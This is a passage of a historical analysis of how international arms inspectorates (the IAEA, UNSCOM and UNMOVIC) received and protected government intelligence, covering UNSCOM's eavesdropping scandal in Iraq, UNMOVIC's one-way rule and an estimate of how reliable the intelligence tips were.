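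The IAEA wanted to make some of this access routine. In 1992 the Board endorsed a rule that states should supply design information before they start building a nuclear facility. In 1995 it accepted environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access. Larger changes needed a new legal agreement, and in May 1997 the Board approved the text of the Additional Protocol. Each state then had to decide whether to accept it.

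A state that accepts the Protocol must tell the agency about much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. It must also report exports of specialised nuclear equipment, and certain research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter every building on a declared nuclear site. They can seek access elsewhere when they have a question or find an inconsistency in the state's information, and they can take environmental samples there too.

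Suppose a provider reports that an unmarked workshop is making centrifuge parts. Under the old rules the state did not have to declare the workshop, and the agency would have needed a special inspection to get in. Under the Protocol the agency can check the state's declaration, ask what the building is for, request a visit and swab its surfaces for traces of uranium. If the tip is wrong, the agency can find out without a confrontation at the Board. But a clean sample would not prove the tip wrong, because a workshop can make centrifuge parts without handling uranium.

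The Protocol also has gaps. Its lists of equipment leave out items that also have non-nuclear uses and anything used to turn nuclear material into a weapon, so inspectors could still have to rely mainly on the provider's evidence when checking a tip about weapon design. By March 2009, 85 states without nuclear weapons had adopted the Protocol. Six others in the treaty, including Iran, had more than one nuclear facility but had not adopted it.

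### Did better secrecy bring in more intelligence?

The Protocol gave inspectors ways to test a tip, but governments still had to be willing to send one. In "The Disclosure Dilemma", Carnegie and Carson argue that an international body can win their cooperation by protecting the information they send. They develop the idea in a draft chapter of their book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, arguing that a body handling secrets should work more like a "bank vault", using the information while keeping it from wide release. Scholars usually value such bodies for spreading information instead. Secrecy adds little if the violator already knows what the provider has found out, or lacks the means to adapt.

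In their 2019 study, Carnegie and Carson test the argument using new data on disclosures of intelligence to the IAEA and an analysis of every case of nuclear proliferation, which guards against choosing only cases that suit the theory. They conclude that when the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

The causal claim is plausible but hard to test, because the agency got better at keeping secrets in the same period that the Cold War ended, Iraq's programme came to light and inspectors gained new powers and techniques. Any of these changes could have encouraged states to share more or discouraged them from building secret plants. The agency may also have tightened its security because more intelligence was already arriving. Acton links the growth in sharing particularly to the investigation of Iran,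 and several providers had strong reasons of their own to share what they knew about that country.

The number of suspected facilities is also a difficult measure to interpret, because suspicion depends on intelligence. The number might fall because fewer states are cheating or because they are hiding it better. It could also rise because states share more intelligence. In the North Korean case, the United States let the agency show its pictures to every government on the Board, so they did not stay within the agency.

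Carnegie and Carson accept that providers gain influence this way, because they still choose what to share. Better secrecy also makes that choice harder for other states to see.

### When exposing a violation may do harm

In an earlier paper, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken compliance. One reason is that a government may care less about breaking a rule once it learns how many others break it. Another is that it may want its own nuclear weapons once it knows a rival is building them.

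Their formal model has three states. One breaks the rule, a second enforces it and has better intelligence, and a third does not know about the violation. The enforcer can publicise the violation or hide it. If it publicises the violation, the violator decides whether to back down, and the third state then decides whether to break the rule too. The enforcer does best to publicise the violation unless the violator would persist and the news would lead the third state to follow.

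The paper tests this prediction against 13 nuclear programmes, using declassified American documents where possible. It finds that the United States hid what it knew about five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of Israel in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The United States publicised the other eight, including North Korea, which American officials expected to comply, according to the paper. The theory concerns what the enforcer expects, so North Korea's refusal in 1993 does not contradict it, but the refusal shows that such expectations can be wrong.

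Carnegie and Carson count a confidential disclosure to an international body as publicity, along with press statements and authorised leaks. Their paper therefore cannot show whether telling the IAEA in private carries the same dangers as telling the world. They also see a drawback in hiding violations, because states that know the enforcer sometimes conceals them may suspect cheating where there is none. They suggest this fear may partly explain why states gave the IAEA a larger role after 1990.

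The 2018 paper also notes that after the Cold War the United States could more easily assemble coalitions against violators, which offers another explanation for the increase in sharing. On the paper's theory, this should have made the United States more willing to disclose what it knew, whether or not the IAEA had become better at protecting secrets.

The two theories also suggest different remedies when a provider stays silent. The draft chapter uses American silence about Pakistan's programme in 1978 to introduce the problem of protecting sources and methods, while the 2018 paper attributes American silence about Pakistan to the fear that other states would follow. A more secure agency could help protect sources and methods. It would do less about the fear that other states would follow, because the IAEA Statute requires inspectors to report a violation to the Director General, who must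 pass the report to the Board, which must then inform all members and the Security Council.

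## UNSCOM's eavesdropping in Iraq and its collapse, 1996–1999

While the IAEA's members were negotiating the Additional Protocol, UNSCOM went beyond receiving intelligence and began to collect it. The change followed a mistake by Ekeus, who in June 1995 sent the Security Council a fairly positive report on Iraq's missiles and chemical weapons in return for Tariq Aziz's promise to satisfy him about biological ones. His American deputy, Charles Duelfer, thought the report was wrong. Two months later Hussein Kamel defected, and the documents that Iraq then handed over had gaps. In November Jordan, acting on information from UNSCOM, intercepted guidance systems for long-range missiles on their way to Iraq. According to *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Duelfer and Sutterlin, 2000), Ekeus "didn't want to be fooled again" and agreed to a separate investigation of how Iraq hid things.

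The investigators hoped to catch Iraq with a prohibited missile, though they expected soldiers to block access to any warehouse that held one. Failing that, they meant to make hiding weapons so much trouble that Iraq would stop. They were also under pressure from the Security Council, where France wanted regular progress reports and members increasingly expected UNSCOM to prove that Iraq was cheating. Duelfer later wondered whether UNSCOM should have refused to take this on, since the burden of proof lay with Iraq.

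### Hiding the weapons and guarding the president

In 1994, Israeli experts gave UNSCOM its first real outline of Iraq's concealment methods. A small group under Nikita Smidovich, a Russian inspector, and later under Scott Ritter developed it into a model of what they called the concealment mechanism. In Ritter and Sutterlin (1998), Ritter describes a network of three-man cells run by Saddam Hussein's secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud. No cell knew of the others, and each could order lorries and men from the Special Republican Guard without telling the soldiers what they were moving. According to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), Kamel gave the CIA a similar picture. He said that the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, which also protected Saddam Hussein, did the hiding.

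UNSCOM tested the model by provoking a reaction. During a no-notice visit, Ritter would post inspectors to note who reached for a radio and which vehicles moved. Sometimes he chose a site where he expected to find nothing, to compare the response. Inspectors who could also listen to the radios might learn who was giving the orders. But a chart of the units, barracks, frequencies and commanders that helped to hide a missile also described the president's bodyguard. Besides helping UNSCOM plan a search, it could help an air force choose targets.

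Ekeus later said that in early 1997 he had told Security Council members about this overlap. An American official told the Washington Post that intelligence gatherers could not separate the two subjects. That was probably true of collecting the signals, but it did not settle who should receive them.

Ritter was frank about the overlap. In October 1998 Sutterlin read him a list of Iraq's complaints that inspectors had examined telecommunications networks, encryption methods and the duty files of military units. "I did everything they said there," Ritter replied. He said he gave his full reports only to the chairman. But with the chairman's permission, he had also worked with experts in Israel, the United States and Britain on the Special Republican Guard. He thought it naive to deny that the information was valuable to those governments.

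### The scanners

Ritter proposed the eavesdropping during a visit to Israel in 1995. He asked Israeli intelligence for commercial scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry, and Ekeus approved their use in 1996. Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman described the operation in a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*.

Inspectors carried the equipment in backpacks. They worked out which frequencies the security organisations used, and recorded warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide material. UNSCOM could not decode the recordings itself, so couriers took them to Britain, Israel and the United States. The results came too late to help on the day of an inspection, but UNSCOM could use them afterwards to understand how Iraq had reacted.

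The Americans were slow to share even that much. In September 1996 Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, met CIA director John Deutch and gave him a written complaint. *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999) quotes it as saying that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" since January and that "to date the commission has been denied access to the data". UN inspectors had taken the risk of carrying the recording equipment. Israel's decoding service, Unit 8200, shared more, supplying complete transcripts, according to Lippman and Gellman.

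In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping and replaced the portable scanners with hidden automatic devices that followed only the frequencies of interest to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The devices sent the signals through a satellite link in a nearby country to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, where staff decoded and translated them. UNSCOM received only partial transcripts, and the United States let only Duelfer and Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus in 1997, see them. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work. UNSCOM could not check this, and its officials grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit Fort Meade and look at the raw material.

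The reasons for the takeover are in dispute. American officials said Ekeus and Butler feared for inspectors' lives if Iraq found the scanners. TIME's sources added that British analysts were tired of decoding thousands of hours of conversation, 99 per cent of it useless. Ritter accused Washington of pressing Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could control the results. In *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999), he said the British left because the Americans would not explain how they meant to use the data. The officials and Ritter may both be partly right, since the new devices removed the danger to inspectors and gave the United States sole control.

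Ritter had his own grievance, because the Americans had cut him off from the intercepts, citing his marriage to a Russian and an investigation into whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel. The Washington Institute thought investigators would soon find that UNSCOM had handled the material as its chairman instructed. When Ritter resigned in August 1998, he said that Washington had stopped giving UNSCOM crucial intelligence, while American officials said that they had stopped giving it only to him. By Ritter's account, which is the only one, an Australian specialist he had sent to Baghdad in July to help with the collection had doubts within weeks. The specialist told him that the volume of data was very high, that nobody had told him whether any of it was useful, and that the operation did not fit UNSCOM's task.

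The US government confirmed in January 1999 that it had installed the devices, and said UNSCOM had asked for the help. The details are less certain. Vest and Madsen point out that the New York Times reported that a single CIA spy had installed one device, while TIME reported that several military intelligence agents had planted bugs around Baghdad.

Duelfer defended the eavesdropping in 2000. UNSCOM already photographed Iraqi convoys from the air to see how they reacted to an inspection, and he thought collecting radio signals was no different in principle from collecting light. The comparison works fairly well for the scanners that inspectors carried in 1996 with their chairman's approval. It is much weaker for the devices of 1998, because the NSA chose the frequencies and decided what to send back, while UNSCOM had chosen the U-2's targets and eventually received the film.

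### The antennas in the camera relays

The other operation had nothing to do with finding weapons. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999) described it on 2 March, relying on anonymous US government employees and documents about the classified programme.

UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites with a remote monitoring system that included video cameras. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman, the American technicians who built and maintained the stations were intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside them and placed some of the stations near important junctions of the Iraqi army's microwave network. Microwave links send a narrow beam from one hilltop to the next, which makes them hard to intercept from an aircraft or satellite.

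The antennas picked up routine communications between Iraqi commanders and their troops. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in "the troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi corps. All the accounts Gellman gathered agreed that UNSCOM had not authorised the collection and received nothing from it. The signals went to American intelligence, which already had a share in the scanner operation but did not want to depend on a multinational body that might change or close.

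Gellman's sources said that, for the same reason, the Americans told neither Ekeus nor Butler, but that the CIA did notify Duelfer so that headquarters staff would not interfere. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. In 2000 he told Sutterlin that governments "were not inserting people into our staff", apart from one or two late, political exceptions, which is hard to reconcile with Gellman's report. The chief engineer told UNSCOM so little about his maintenance visits that he clashed repeatedly with its director of operations, James Moore, an American air force colonel whom Washington eventually recalled.

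Other people noticed signs of the operation. UNSCOM technicians detected short radio bursts from the ground when U-2 aircraft passed overhead, but could not find the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters. Britain intercepted the agent's message and asked the NSA about it in May 1997, but got no explanation.

Ekeus did not believe the story. He said Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong. Ritter also insisted that no American spies could have worked under UNSCOM's cover without his knowledge, though intelligence veterans told Vest and Madsen that he probably would not have known. The US government has a reason to stay silent, since confirming the operation would expose its methods. Its spokesmen neither confirmed nor denied the story, but they declined to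 repeat an official's assurance of 7 January that the United States had not put agents on UN teams. Gellman's report is credible because it draws on documents and several sources, but officials have not confirmed it as they have the scanner operation.

### The disclosures of 1999

The Washington Post published part of the story on 12 October 1998. It revealed an operation called "Shake the Tree" that timed inspections so that American intelligence could watch and listen as Iraq moved its weapons. At the government's request, the Post left out how the listening worked. On 6 January 1999 the Post and the Boston Globe reported that UNSCOM had taken part in the eavesdropping. FAIR, an American media-criticism group, notes that Colum Lynch of the Globe was widely credited with breaking the story. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet, observed that the Globe described the eavesdropping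 in much more detail and covered Ritter's role, which the Post omitted.

The Post's sources were confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General. They said that he had convincing evidence that the United States had used UNSCOM to penetrate Saddam Hussein's security apparatus, and one adviser said the UN could not join an effort to overthrow a member state. In public, Annan's office said that he did not supervise UNSCOM and had "no knowledge of any of these alleged activities". He told senior staff the same, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?*

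Some of Annan's advisers acknowledged to Gellman that Annan wanted to push Butler into resigning, and another said Annan would rather have the press report the matter than confront Washington himself. Green Left Weekly's *Spies in UNSCOM* (2002) recalls that the Post's own editorial page called this a "gutless ploy". These motives for talking are a reason for caution about how the advisers described American aims. But the American government soon confirmed the eavesdropping, so that part of the story no longer depended on them.

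Until 7 January, American officials denied using intelligence gathered with UNSCOM for their own purposes. That day they changed their defence, saying that the eavesdropping had served UNSCOM's mandate and that UN resolutions had called on states to help. Anything the United States learned about Saddam Hussein's security was a bonus, they said, and it was Iraq's fault for using the same units to protect him and to hide weapons from inspectors. One intelligence official asked TIME, "are we supposed to put our fingers in our ears?" This argument applies to information that arrived by accident, but not to the antennas in the camera relays. It also does not explain why the United States alone chose the frequencies and kept the full recordings. On 23 February, a week before Gellman's report on the antennas appeared, a State Department spokesman was still dismissing charges of American espionage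 inside UNSCOM as material for Iraqi propaganda.

Butler said in January that he had never approved helping any government for its own ends. According to UN officials, he also told Annan's aides that he knew of no eavesdropping under cover of inspections. If they reported him correctly, that is hard to reconcile with the American statement that he had been receiving the intercepts since March 1998. His denial about the antennas is more convincing, because Gellman's sources said the Americans had kept the operation from him. He reportedly told associates that, if the story was true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers".

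### The December 1998 air strikes

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq from 16 to 19 December 1998 in Operation Desert Fox, just after UNSCOM had withdrawn its staff. The operation's official purpose was to reduce Iraq's ability to make prohibited weapons and threaten its neighbours. In *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*, Weiner (1999) reported suspicions that the Americans had used UNSCOM's information to find units close to Saddam Hussein.

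On the same day William Arkin, an independent defence analyst, published a study of the target list in the Washington Post. Of the 100 targets, 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces, secret police, guards and transport units. Another 35 were part of the air defences, and only 13 were weapons or missile facilities. The military put the headquarters and barracks of the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard in a category called "weapons of mass destruction security". The attackers hit all 18 targets in that category.

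Arkin wrote that the folders UNSCOM had compiled for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used. He relied on the target list and on almost a dozen unnamed officers and analysts. But a senior intelligence official told TIME that the hidden devices had supplied useful information but "helped us only moderately". Lippman and Gellman's sources also thought that the intelligence Washington had kept was of little value against the Iraqi government.

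The list alone does not show where the information came from. The Americans also had satellites, defectors and years of talks with returning inspectors, and they had bombed some of the same places in 1991. Still, Ritter had said before the strikes that he shared his work on the Special Republican Guard with American experts, and very likely some of it reached the people who chose the targets. UNSCOM's work therefore likely helped the targeting, but the evidence does not show how much the intercepts added or that UNSCOM's leaders intended to help.

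Some of the help need not have involved eavesdropping, since the attackers had learned from ordinary monitoring what was worth destroying. Arkin noted that UNSCOM's cameras watched all the suspected missile facilities on the list, and that its staff had catalogued equipment there that Iraq could not replace.

### How far the scandal ended UNSCOM

The disclosures damaged UNSCOM's credibility, but it had already lost its access to Iraq. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Iraq banned weapons inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. Ritter told Sutterlin that "UNSCOM's dead" on 27 October, ten weeks before the Post and the Globe reported UNSCOM's part in the eavesdropping.

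The Security Council's support had been weakening for years. Duelfer dates its last agreement on using force to June 1996, when Iraq blocked inspectors at several sites of the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization. The Council sent Ekeus to Baghdad to demand immediate access. He returned with a procedure more favorable to Iraq, under which inspectors would wait outside a "sensitive" site until a senior Iraqi arrived, which took about an hour and a half in the capital. Duelfer thought this undid Washington's work to build support for a strike. Mylroie (1998), in *UNSCOM, the US, and Iraq's Proscribed Weapons*, a newsletter very critical of the Clinton administration, maintains that Ekeus compromised because Washington would not back him with a threat of force.

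The next two years brought more concessions. In 1997 Iraq barred American inspectors, and Russia proposed that each permanent member of the Council have its own deputy chairman at UNSCOM. In February 1998 Annan negotiated special rules for visits to presidential sites, with diplomats accompanying the inspectors. Duelfer believed that the talks treated UNSCOM and Iraq as equal parties to a dispute. According to a high-ranking American official whom Mylroie quotes from the Washington Post, the United States itself decided that spring to slow the most provocative inspections so that Butler could not set off a war.

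Secrecy made UNSCOM harder to defend. Kamel had told Ekeus that Iraq was paying one of UNSCOM's translators, and Ritter believed that Russian inspectors reported to their embassy in Baghdad, which briefed Tariq Aziz. UNSCOM therefore kept its reasons for searches secret, even from the Council. When Iraq stopped a team at the gate and called the visit a provocation, the inspectors could not explain what they were looking for.

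Ritter blamed the bombing for the final break and told Weiner that "the U.S. killed UNSCOM". The strikes made Iraq less likely to readmit inspectors, but it had already shut them out, and Russia, France and China wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring. The disclosures added a reason to replace UNSCOM itself. Russia called for its abolition, and Butler, whom Council members had criticised before the scandal, announced on 4 February that he would not seek another term.

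The report about the antennas in the monitoring system gave Iraq grounds to suspect any camera relay that foreign technicians installed. Every proposal for the future depended on that system, whereas the scanners were part of the hunt for hidden weapons, which several Council members were ready to give up. The Council had already asked a panel under Celso Amorim to recommend how monitoring could start again.

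## UNMOVIC: intelligence in one direction only, 1999–2003

The panel had 20 members, including Charles Duelfer and Nikita Smidovich from UNSCOM. It met in late February and late March 1999, and the Washington Post published its report on the hidden antennas between the two sessions. Amorim (1999) sent the panel's conclusions to the Security Council in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*. Two short paragraphs of the conclusions deal with intelligence.

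One is mainly about secrecy. The inspectorate should protect its providers' sources and methods and its own inspection plans, and it needs clear procedures for receiving, storing and giving access to sensitive information. The other contains the panel's test for information (credibility and relevance to the mandate) and the one-way rule: "The substantive relationship with intelligence providers should be one-way only". The panel allowed some dialogue with providers "for clarifications and refinement of assessments", and added that nobody should use the monitoring system for purposes outside the Council's resolutions.

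This exception is hard to keep narrow. Suppose a provider reports chemical shells in the north bunker of a depot, and inspectors find the bunker empty. If they ask whether the provider might have meant the south bunker, they reveal that they searched the north one and found no shells. The panel did not say who should decide when a question reveals too much.

The panel made other recommendations that also addressed UNSCOM's troubles. It wanted an independent source of funding as well as staff employed by the UN. It also asked for specifications for all monitoring equipment in Iraq, "including power units", and for qualified people to maintain it. The report does not mention the antennas in the camera relays, but this advice closely matches that problem.

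### How UNMOVIC applied the rules

Hans Blix, who had left the IAEA in 1997, became UNMOVIC's chairman in March 2000. Governments could give intelligence only to him or to a new office for outside information. According to UNMOVIC, the office could ask a provider to clarify a report and indicate what kinds of information would be useful, but intelligence was to flow only inwards. A single point of entry makes it easier to know who has seen a document and prevents a provider from quietly briefing an inspector it trusts. Blix also stopped sending teams through Gateway, the briefing office in Bahrain, and staged them through Cyprus instead.

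UNMOVIC hired nearly all its headquarters staff on fixed-term UN contracts. For inspections, it also drew on a roster of trained specialists from more than 50 countries, whom it paid as UN staff too. A share of Iraq's oil revenue covered the costs, as it had for UNSCOM since 1996, so Blix did not have to ask governments for money as Ekeus had.

Under the new policy, UNMOVIC lost a source of expertise. Governments had lent UNSCOM some of their best specialists free of charge, especially in the early years, and these people were hard to replace because few people have produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk. UNMOVIC kept about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. A UN contract changes who pays inspectors and who can dismiss them, but it cannot guarantee that they have no loyalty to a former employer.

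UNMOVIC could also buy its own satellite pictures, which UNSCOM had hardly been able to do. By 2003 commercial satellites could show details about 60 centimetres across. UNMOVIC's analysts used these pictures alongside those from governments, and could now check the governments' pictures to some extent. Blix (2003) reported in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that UNMOVIC was also preparing to use American U-2s, French Mirages and German drones, and that Russia had offered an Antonov with night vision. Iraq had resisted the U-2 flights, and Blix thought it found them easier to accept as part of an international operation.

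The last big change was to separate analysis from operations. At UNSCOM, the same small staff had planned the inspections and assessed the results, which left them little time to study material from outside. UNMOVIC gave the two jobs to different divisions and planned to rotate people between them. The separation could also have helped UNMOVIC judge intelligence, since someone who chose a site based on a tip may be reluctant to conclude that the tip was wrong. But during the inspections, the divisions competed for the few experienced people, and the rotation did not work as planned.

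None of these measures could stop a government from taking information UNMOVIC did not give it. A member state had helped provide the encryption for messages between Baghdad and New York, and the inspectors knew some countries could probably break it. They cared most about keeping Iraq from reading the messages, and sent their most sensitive material by messenger. Blix later joked to a British inquiry about claims that the United States and Britain had bugged UN offices. His only complaint was that "they could have listened more carefully", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*.

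UNMOVIC's own oversight also had a gap. A College of Commissioners reviewed its reports before they went to the Council. The commissioners served as individuals but sometimes expressed national views. By Blix's account, the British and American commissioners passed their foreign ministers a long draft on unresolved weapons questions in March 2003, before other Council members had it. The draft contained UNMOVIC's own analysis rather than raw intelligence, but the two governments that received it early were among UNMOVIC's main intelligence providers.

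### The case for telling providers what inspectors found

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, thought it short-sighted to cut off all feedback to intelligence agencies. If a defector names several sites and inspectors find nothing at any of them, the agency that relies on the defector needs to know. Otherwise it may go on believing the defector and passing on bad tips. Feedback lets an agency correct its assessments and send better information. It also shows a government that inspectors are using its information properly, and it can help the government's prosecutors if inspectors find a machine in Iraq that a firm exported illegally.

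The institute did not regard this as spying. Inspectors would share relevant findings under a controlled procedure, and states could not use the inspectors for intelligence missions outside their mandate. The institute argued that such exchanges had been critical to many of the most successful inspections of the 1990s. Kay's debriefings at Gateway give that claim some support.

In a later review, UNMOVIC acknowledged that any provider would want to know whether its information was good, and that the one-way rule may have discouraged some governments from sharing. It could not tell how much they had withheld for that reason and how much because they feared leaks. It still thought the rule had strengthened its independence.

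The one-way rule was probably not the main obstacle, though. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, from June 2003, Blix recalled that he received little intelligence at first. More came after the Council adopted Resolution 1441 and President George W. Bush met him and Mohamed ElBaradei, his successor at the IAEA. The rule had not changed, but Washington had become more willing to help. From about January 2003, Blix complained that the sites governments suggested were not interesting, and no longer about how many they suggested.

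UNMOVIC did not apply the rule rigidly either. Blix later said that it had probably told providers whether it had found anything at the sites they named, and he thought this reasonable. He also told the Security Council in public that inspectors had followed tips to places with no prohibited items. So Washington and London had at least some of the feedback the institute wanted them to have. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Blix told the British inquiry that the two governments should have realised from this feedback that their sources were poor.

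More detailed feedback could have been dangerous. Blix told the Council that some tips had led inspectors to conventional munitions, which Iraq was allowed to have. The United States was then preparing to invade, and a report on exactly what was in each building would have helped its air force choose targets. A provider can learn something about a source from being told whether the item was there, without an inventory of everything else in the building.

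### Three dozen sites and three finds

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003. They covered 411 sites, 88 of which nobody had inspected before. The sites included factories, palaces, military stores, farms and private homes. Iraq almost always gave inspectors prompt access, and Blix saw no convincing evidence that it knew in advance where they were going.

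The Christian Science Monitor reported that British and American intelligence had suggested about three dozen of the sites, which is fewer than one in ten. The count is not exact, and Blix has also spoken of about 30 visits based on some 100 tips. Britain's Iraq Inquiry recorded that the UK used about 30 pieces of intelligence, from people and satellites, to suggest 19 sites. UNMOVIC visited seven of the 19, examined part of another and checked one more with ground-penetrating radar.

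The Los Angeles Times' *Blix's Final Words to Security Council on Iraq Are of Caution* reported that Blix said in June 2003, "Only in three cases did we find anything", and that none of the three concerned weapons of mass destruction. The IAEA later published his list of the three finds: a stash of nuclear documents, some "Vulcan boosters" and several empty warheads for chemical weapons.

The documents, most of them about using lasers to enrich uranium, were in a private home. Iraq should have declared them, but inspectors learned nothing new from them, and the IAEA had been investigating Iraq's laser work since 1994. The find fit earlier intelligence that Iraq was hiding its archives in farmhouses and homes. But Blix thought a scientist might have taken papers home from work, and inspectors never found a second cache.

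The boosters were apparently missile engines that Iraq had imported in breach of UN resolutions. If so, the tip added less than it seems to, because Iraq had admitted importing engines in its December 2002 declaration. Blix (2003), in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, said inspections had confirmed the presence of a relatively large number of engines, some imported as late as 2002.

The warheads caused the most excitement. Inspectors found 12 in January and then, Blix thought, another four. At the time he asked the Council whether they were the tip of an iceberg or pieces of ice that had broken up long before, and by June he leaned towards the second. They may not belong on the list. Blix later said that inspectors had found them without a tip-off, at a site Iraq had declared, which would mean that intelligence led to two finds.

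UNMOVIC's clearest proof of a violation came from data that Iraq supplied, not from intelligence. Iraq had declared its Al Samoud 2 missile, and UNMOVIC asked experts from several countries to study the data. They all agreed that the missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq had destroyed about 70 of the missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision by the time the inspectors left.

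Tips that turned up no prohibited items still had some value. Blix pointed out that a visit could rule out the presence of a prohibited item at a particular site. Inspectors also found munitions at some of the sites, which showed that Iraq moved ordinary weapons around the country. An analyst who saw lorries leaving a depot therefore had an innocent explanation to consider.

### Powell's presentation and Blix's reply

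On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented his government's evidence to the Security Council. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite pictures and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He also argued that Iraq had been cleaning up sites and removing evidence before inspectors arrived.

Blix answered nine days later and commented on only one of the clean-ups, at a munitions depot that UNMOVIC knew. American analysts had identified lorries there as chemical decontamination vehicles and believed that Iraq had moved prohibited munitions because an inspection was coming. Blix noted that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart. Iraq had also declared the depot, so it would have expected inspectors to visit and had little reason to keep anything prohibited there. He thought the movement could "just as easily have been a routine activity".

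The American reading could still have been right, and Blix did not claim otherwise. But the pictures showed only that something had moved during those weeks, not why. The analysts had inferred the reason from their belief that Iraq was hiding weapons. They had good reason for that belief, since Iraq had carried its calutrons away on lorries in 1991.

Blix also explained why he could not adopt Powell's conclusions. Governments had many sources that inspectors lacked, he said, but inspectors could report only on evidence that they could examine for themselves and present in public. He had applied this standard when one of his inspectors showed him evidence, which he found convincing, that Iraq still had anthrax. Part of it rested on a CIA document that the agency would not let UNMOVIC see, so Blix refused to assert that the anthrax existed, although he suspected that it did.

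The mobile laboratories were harder to check because they had no fixed address. Inspectors followed up the reports at both declared and undeclared sites. By 7 March they had seen mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and large containers of seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of prohibited work, Blix told the Council (CNN, 2003). UNMOVIC was considering random road checks, in which Iraqi staff would stop lorries and inspectors would arrive by helicopter to take samples, but the war began before it could try them.

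After the invasion, American forces found vehicles that they took for the laboratories. The Iraqis claimed that the vehicles made hydrogen for weather balloons. In June, Blix told Arms Control Today that the vehicles did not match any of the photographs Iraq had given UNMOVIC. He found this puzzling, but thought the American search teams had jumped to conclusions. According to the Acronym Institute, a British review under Lord Butler found in July 2004 that British intelligence had relied too much on Iraqi dissidents and had since withdrawn, as unreliable, claims that Iraq had recently produced biological agents.

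By then Blix had already lost some of his faith in intelligence. He first became suspicious in the autumn of 2002 over the claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger, which later turned out to rest partly on forged documents. In February 2003 he warned Tony Blair, the British prime minister, and Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, that there might be little to find. He told Blair it would be paradoxical to invade with 250,000 men and discover very little. But he still believed Iraq had some prohibited items.

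### The sites the CIA did not share

On 6 March 2003 Rice assured Senator Carl Levin in a letter that the US had briefed inspectors on "every high or medium priority" site that its intelligence agencies had identified. CIA director George Tenet had given similar assurances.

These assurances were false. In the Congressional Record (2004), Levin reported that the CIA had declassified the figures in January 2004, after resisting for a year. The CIA had not shared 21 of the 105 high- and medium-priority sites on its list, or a fifth of them. Democracy Now!'s *CIA Admits It Didn't Give Weapons Data to the UN* (2004) reported that Levin, a Democrat, accused the Bush administration of deliberately withholding the information. The CIA's figures do not show why it did not share these sites. It may have been protecting sources, or different offices may have misunderstood one another.

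The missing sites would probably not have changed what UNMOVIC found. In June 2003 Blix assumed that American teams had by then visited the listed sites his inspectors had not reached, and those teams had found no weapons either. But the assurance that inspectors had received every important lead mattered before the war, because critics could use it to blame the inspectors for finding nothing. Afterwards, American officials made a related complaint to reporters that Blix's teams had visited only 10 per cent of the suspected sites the CIA had identified.

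UNMOVIC could not discover for itself when a CIA list was incomplete, and nothing obliged the CIA to tell it. The one-way rule restricted only what UNMOVIC could tell the CIA.

### What 36 empty sites could prove

The visits allow a rough estimate of how good the tips were. If each tip independently has a chance p of leading to a site with weapons, and inspectors always find weapons that are there, the chance that all three dozen visits (taken as 36) find nothing is (1 − p)^36. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 8 per cent, so with 95 per cent confidence, no more than about 8 in 100 such tips were right. If there were only 30 visits, the limit rises to about 9.5 per cent.

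The tips may not have been independent. Blix said that defectors had named many of the sites, and one defector may name several. If only six people had supplied all 36 tips, and each person's tips were either all correct or all wrong, the inspectors would in effect have tested six sources, and six failures in a row would put the limit at about 39 per cent. Satellite tips can also be wrong together, if the same analysts misjudge what a certain kind of building is for.

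Inspectors could also have missed something. They would probably have noticed a large stock of chemical shells, but Blix admitted that Iraq could hide documents or vials with a few hours' warning. Weapons might have been underground or on the move, and UNMOVIC examined only part of one site that Britain had suggested. If a visit had an even chance of finding any weapons present, the limit would double to about 16 per cent. UNMOVIC did not choose the sites at random, so those it visited may have been better or worse leads than the rest of the list.

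Even the lowest limit, 8 per cent, would allow for weapons at eight of 100 sites. The more a government trusted its tips, the more the failures should have weakened its belief that Iraq had weapons. Suppose an official was 90 per cent sure in November that the weapons existed, and expected one tip in ten to lead to them if they did. On the same assumptions about independence and detection, 36 failures should have cut that confidence to about 17 per cent. An official who expected only one tip in fifty to succeed should still have been about 81 per cent sure.

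## The forged Niger uranium documents, 2002–2003

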